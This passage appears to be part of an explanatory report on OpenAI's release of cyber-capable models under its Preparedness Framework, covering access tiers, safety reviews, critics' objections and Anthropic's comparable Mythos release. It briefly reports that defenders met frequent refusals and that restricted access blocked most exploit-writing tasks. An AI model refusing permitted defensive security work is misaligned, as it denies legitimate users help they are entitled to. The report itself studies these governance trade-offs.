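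GPT-6 Cyber also shows why OpenAI wants to release such models. The company used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classified as high severity. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, a search that prepared patches for 948 potential problems in the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per problem. An attacker with similar access would benefit from the same low cost.

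OpenAI continued to change its procedures after Astra's release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These changes address the stages of development that the 2025 framework covered least well, but they do not specify how much risk is acceptable.

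### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

OpenAI argues that defenders should be able to find flaws before attackers do, but that giving everyone unrestricted access would also help attackers. It expected Astra's safeguards to be more inconvenient at launch than it ultimately intends. In the published results, Astra completed only 2.4% of exploit-writing tasks under ordinary access. This could inconvenience defenders, who need some of those exploits to prove that flaws are real and decide which to fix first.

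Some security researchers complained that even Daybreak Blue is too restrictive. According to The Vanguard USA, they argue that attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, while defenders have to work within OpenAI's limits. The objection is strongest for tasks that open-weight models already do well. For capabilities that only Astra has, looser access would help defenders but also give attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many defenders were encountering frequent refusals from several developers' models.

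Other critics thought the framework required too little of OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the 2025 version wasn't "much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The second objection proved largely right in August, when OpenAI had to design much of that response after the warning arrived. The first was partly answered, because the framework contributed to a costly delay, but OpenAI itself decided when it had done enough to end that delay.

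Anthropic faced a similar problem with its Mythos models, although its May 2025 policy had set no formal cyber threshold and the company had since dropped its pledge to pause. It still released a safer version of Mythos in June. Axios reports that Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, described the company as "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

Both companies therefore restricted dangerous cyber capabilities, and doing so did not require a formal threshold. But OpenAI's threshold gave outsiders a written definition and a stated consequence to check the company's conduct against. It also applied before release, when customers and outside researchers usually cannot see what a model can do.
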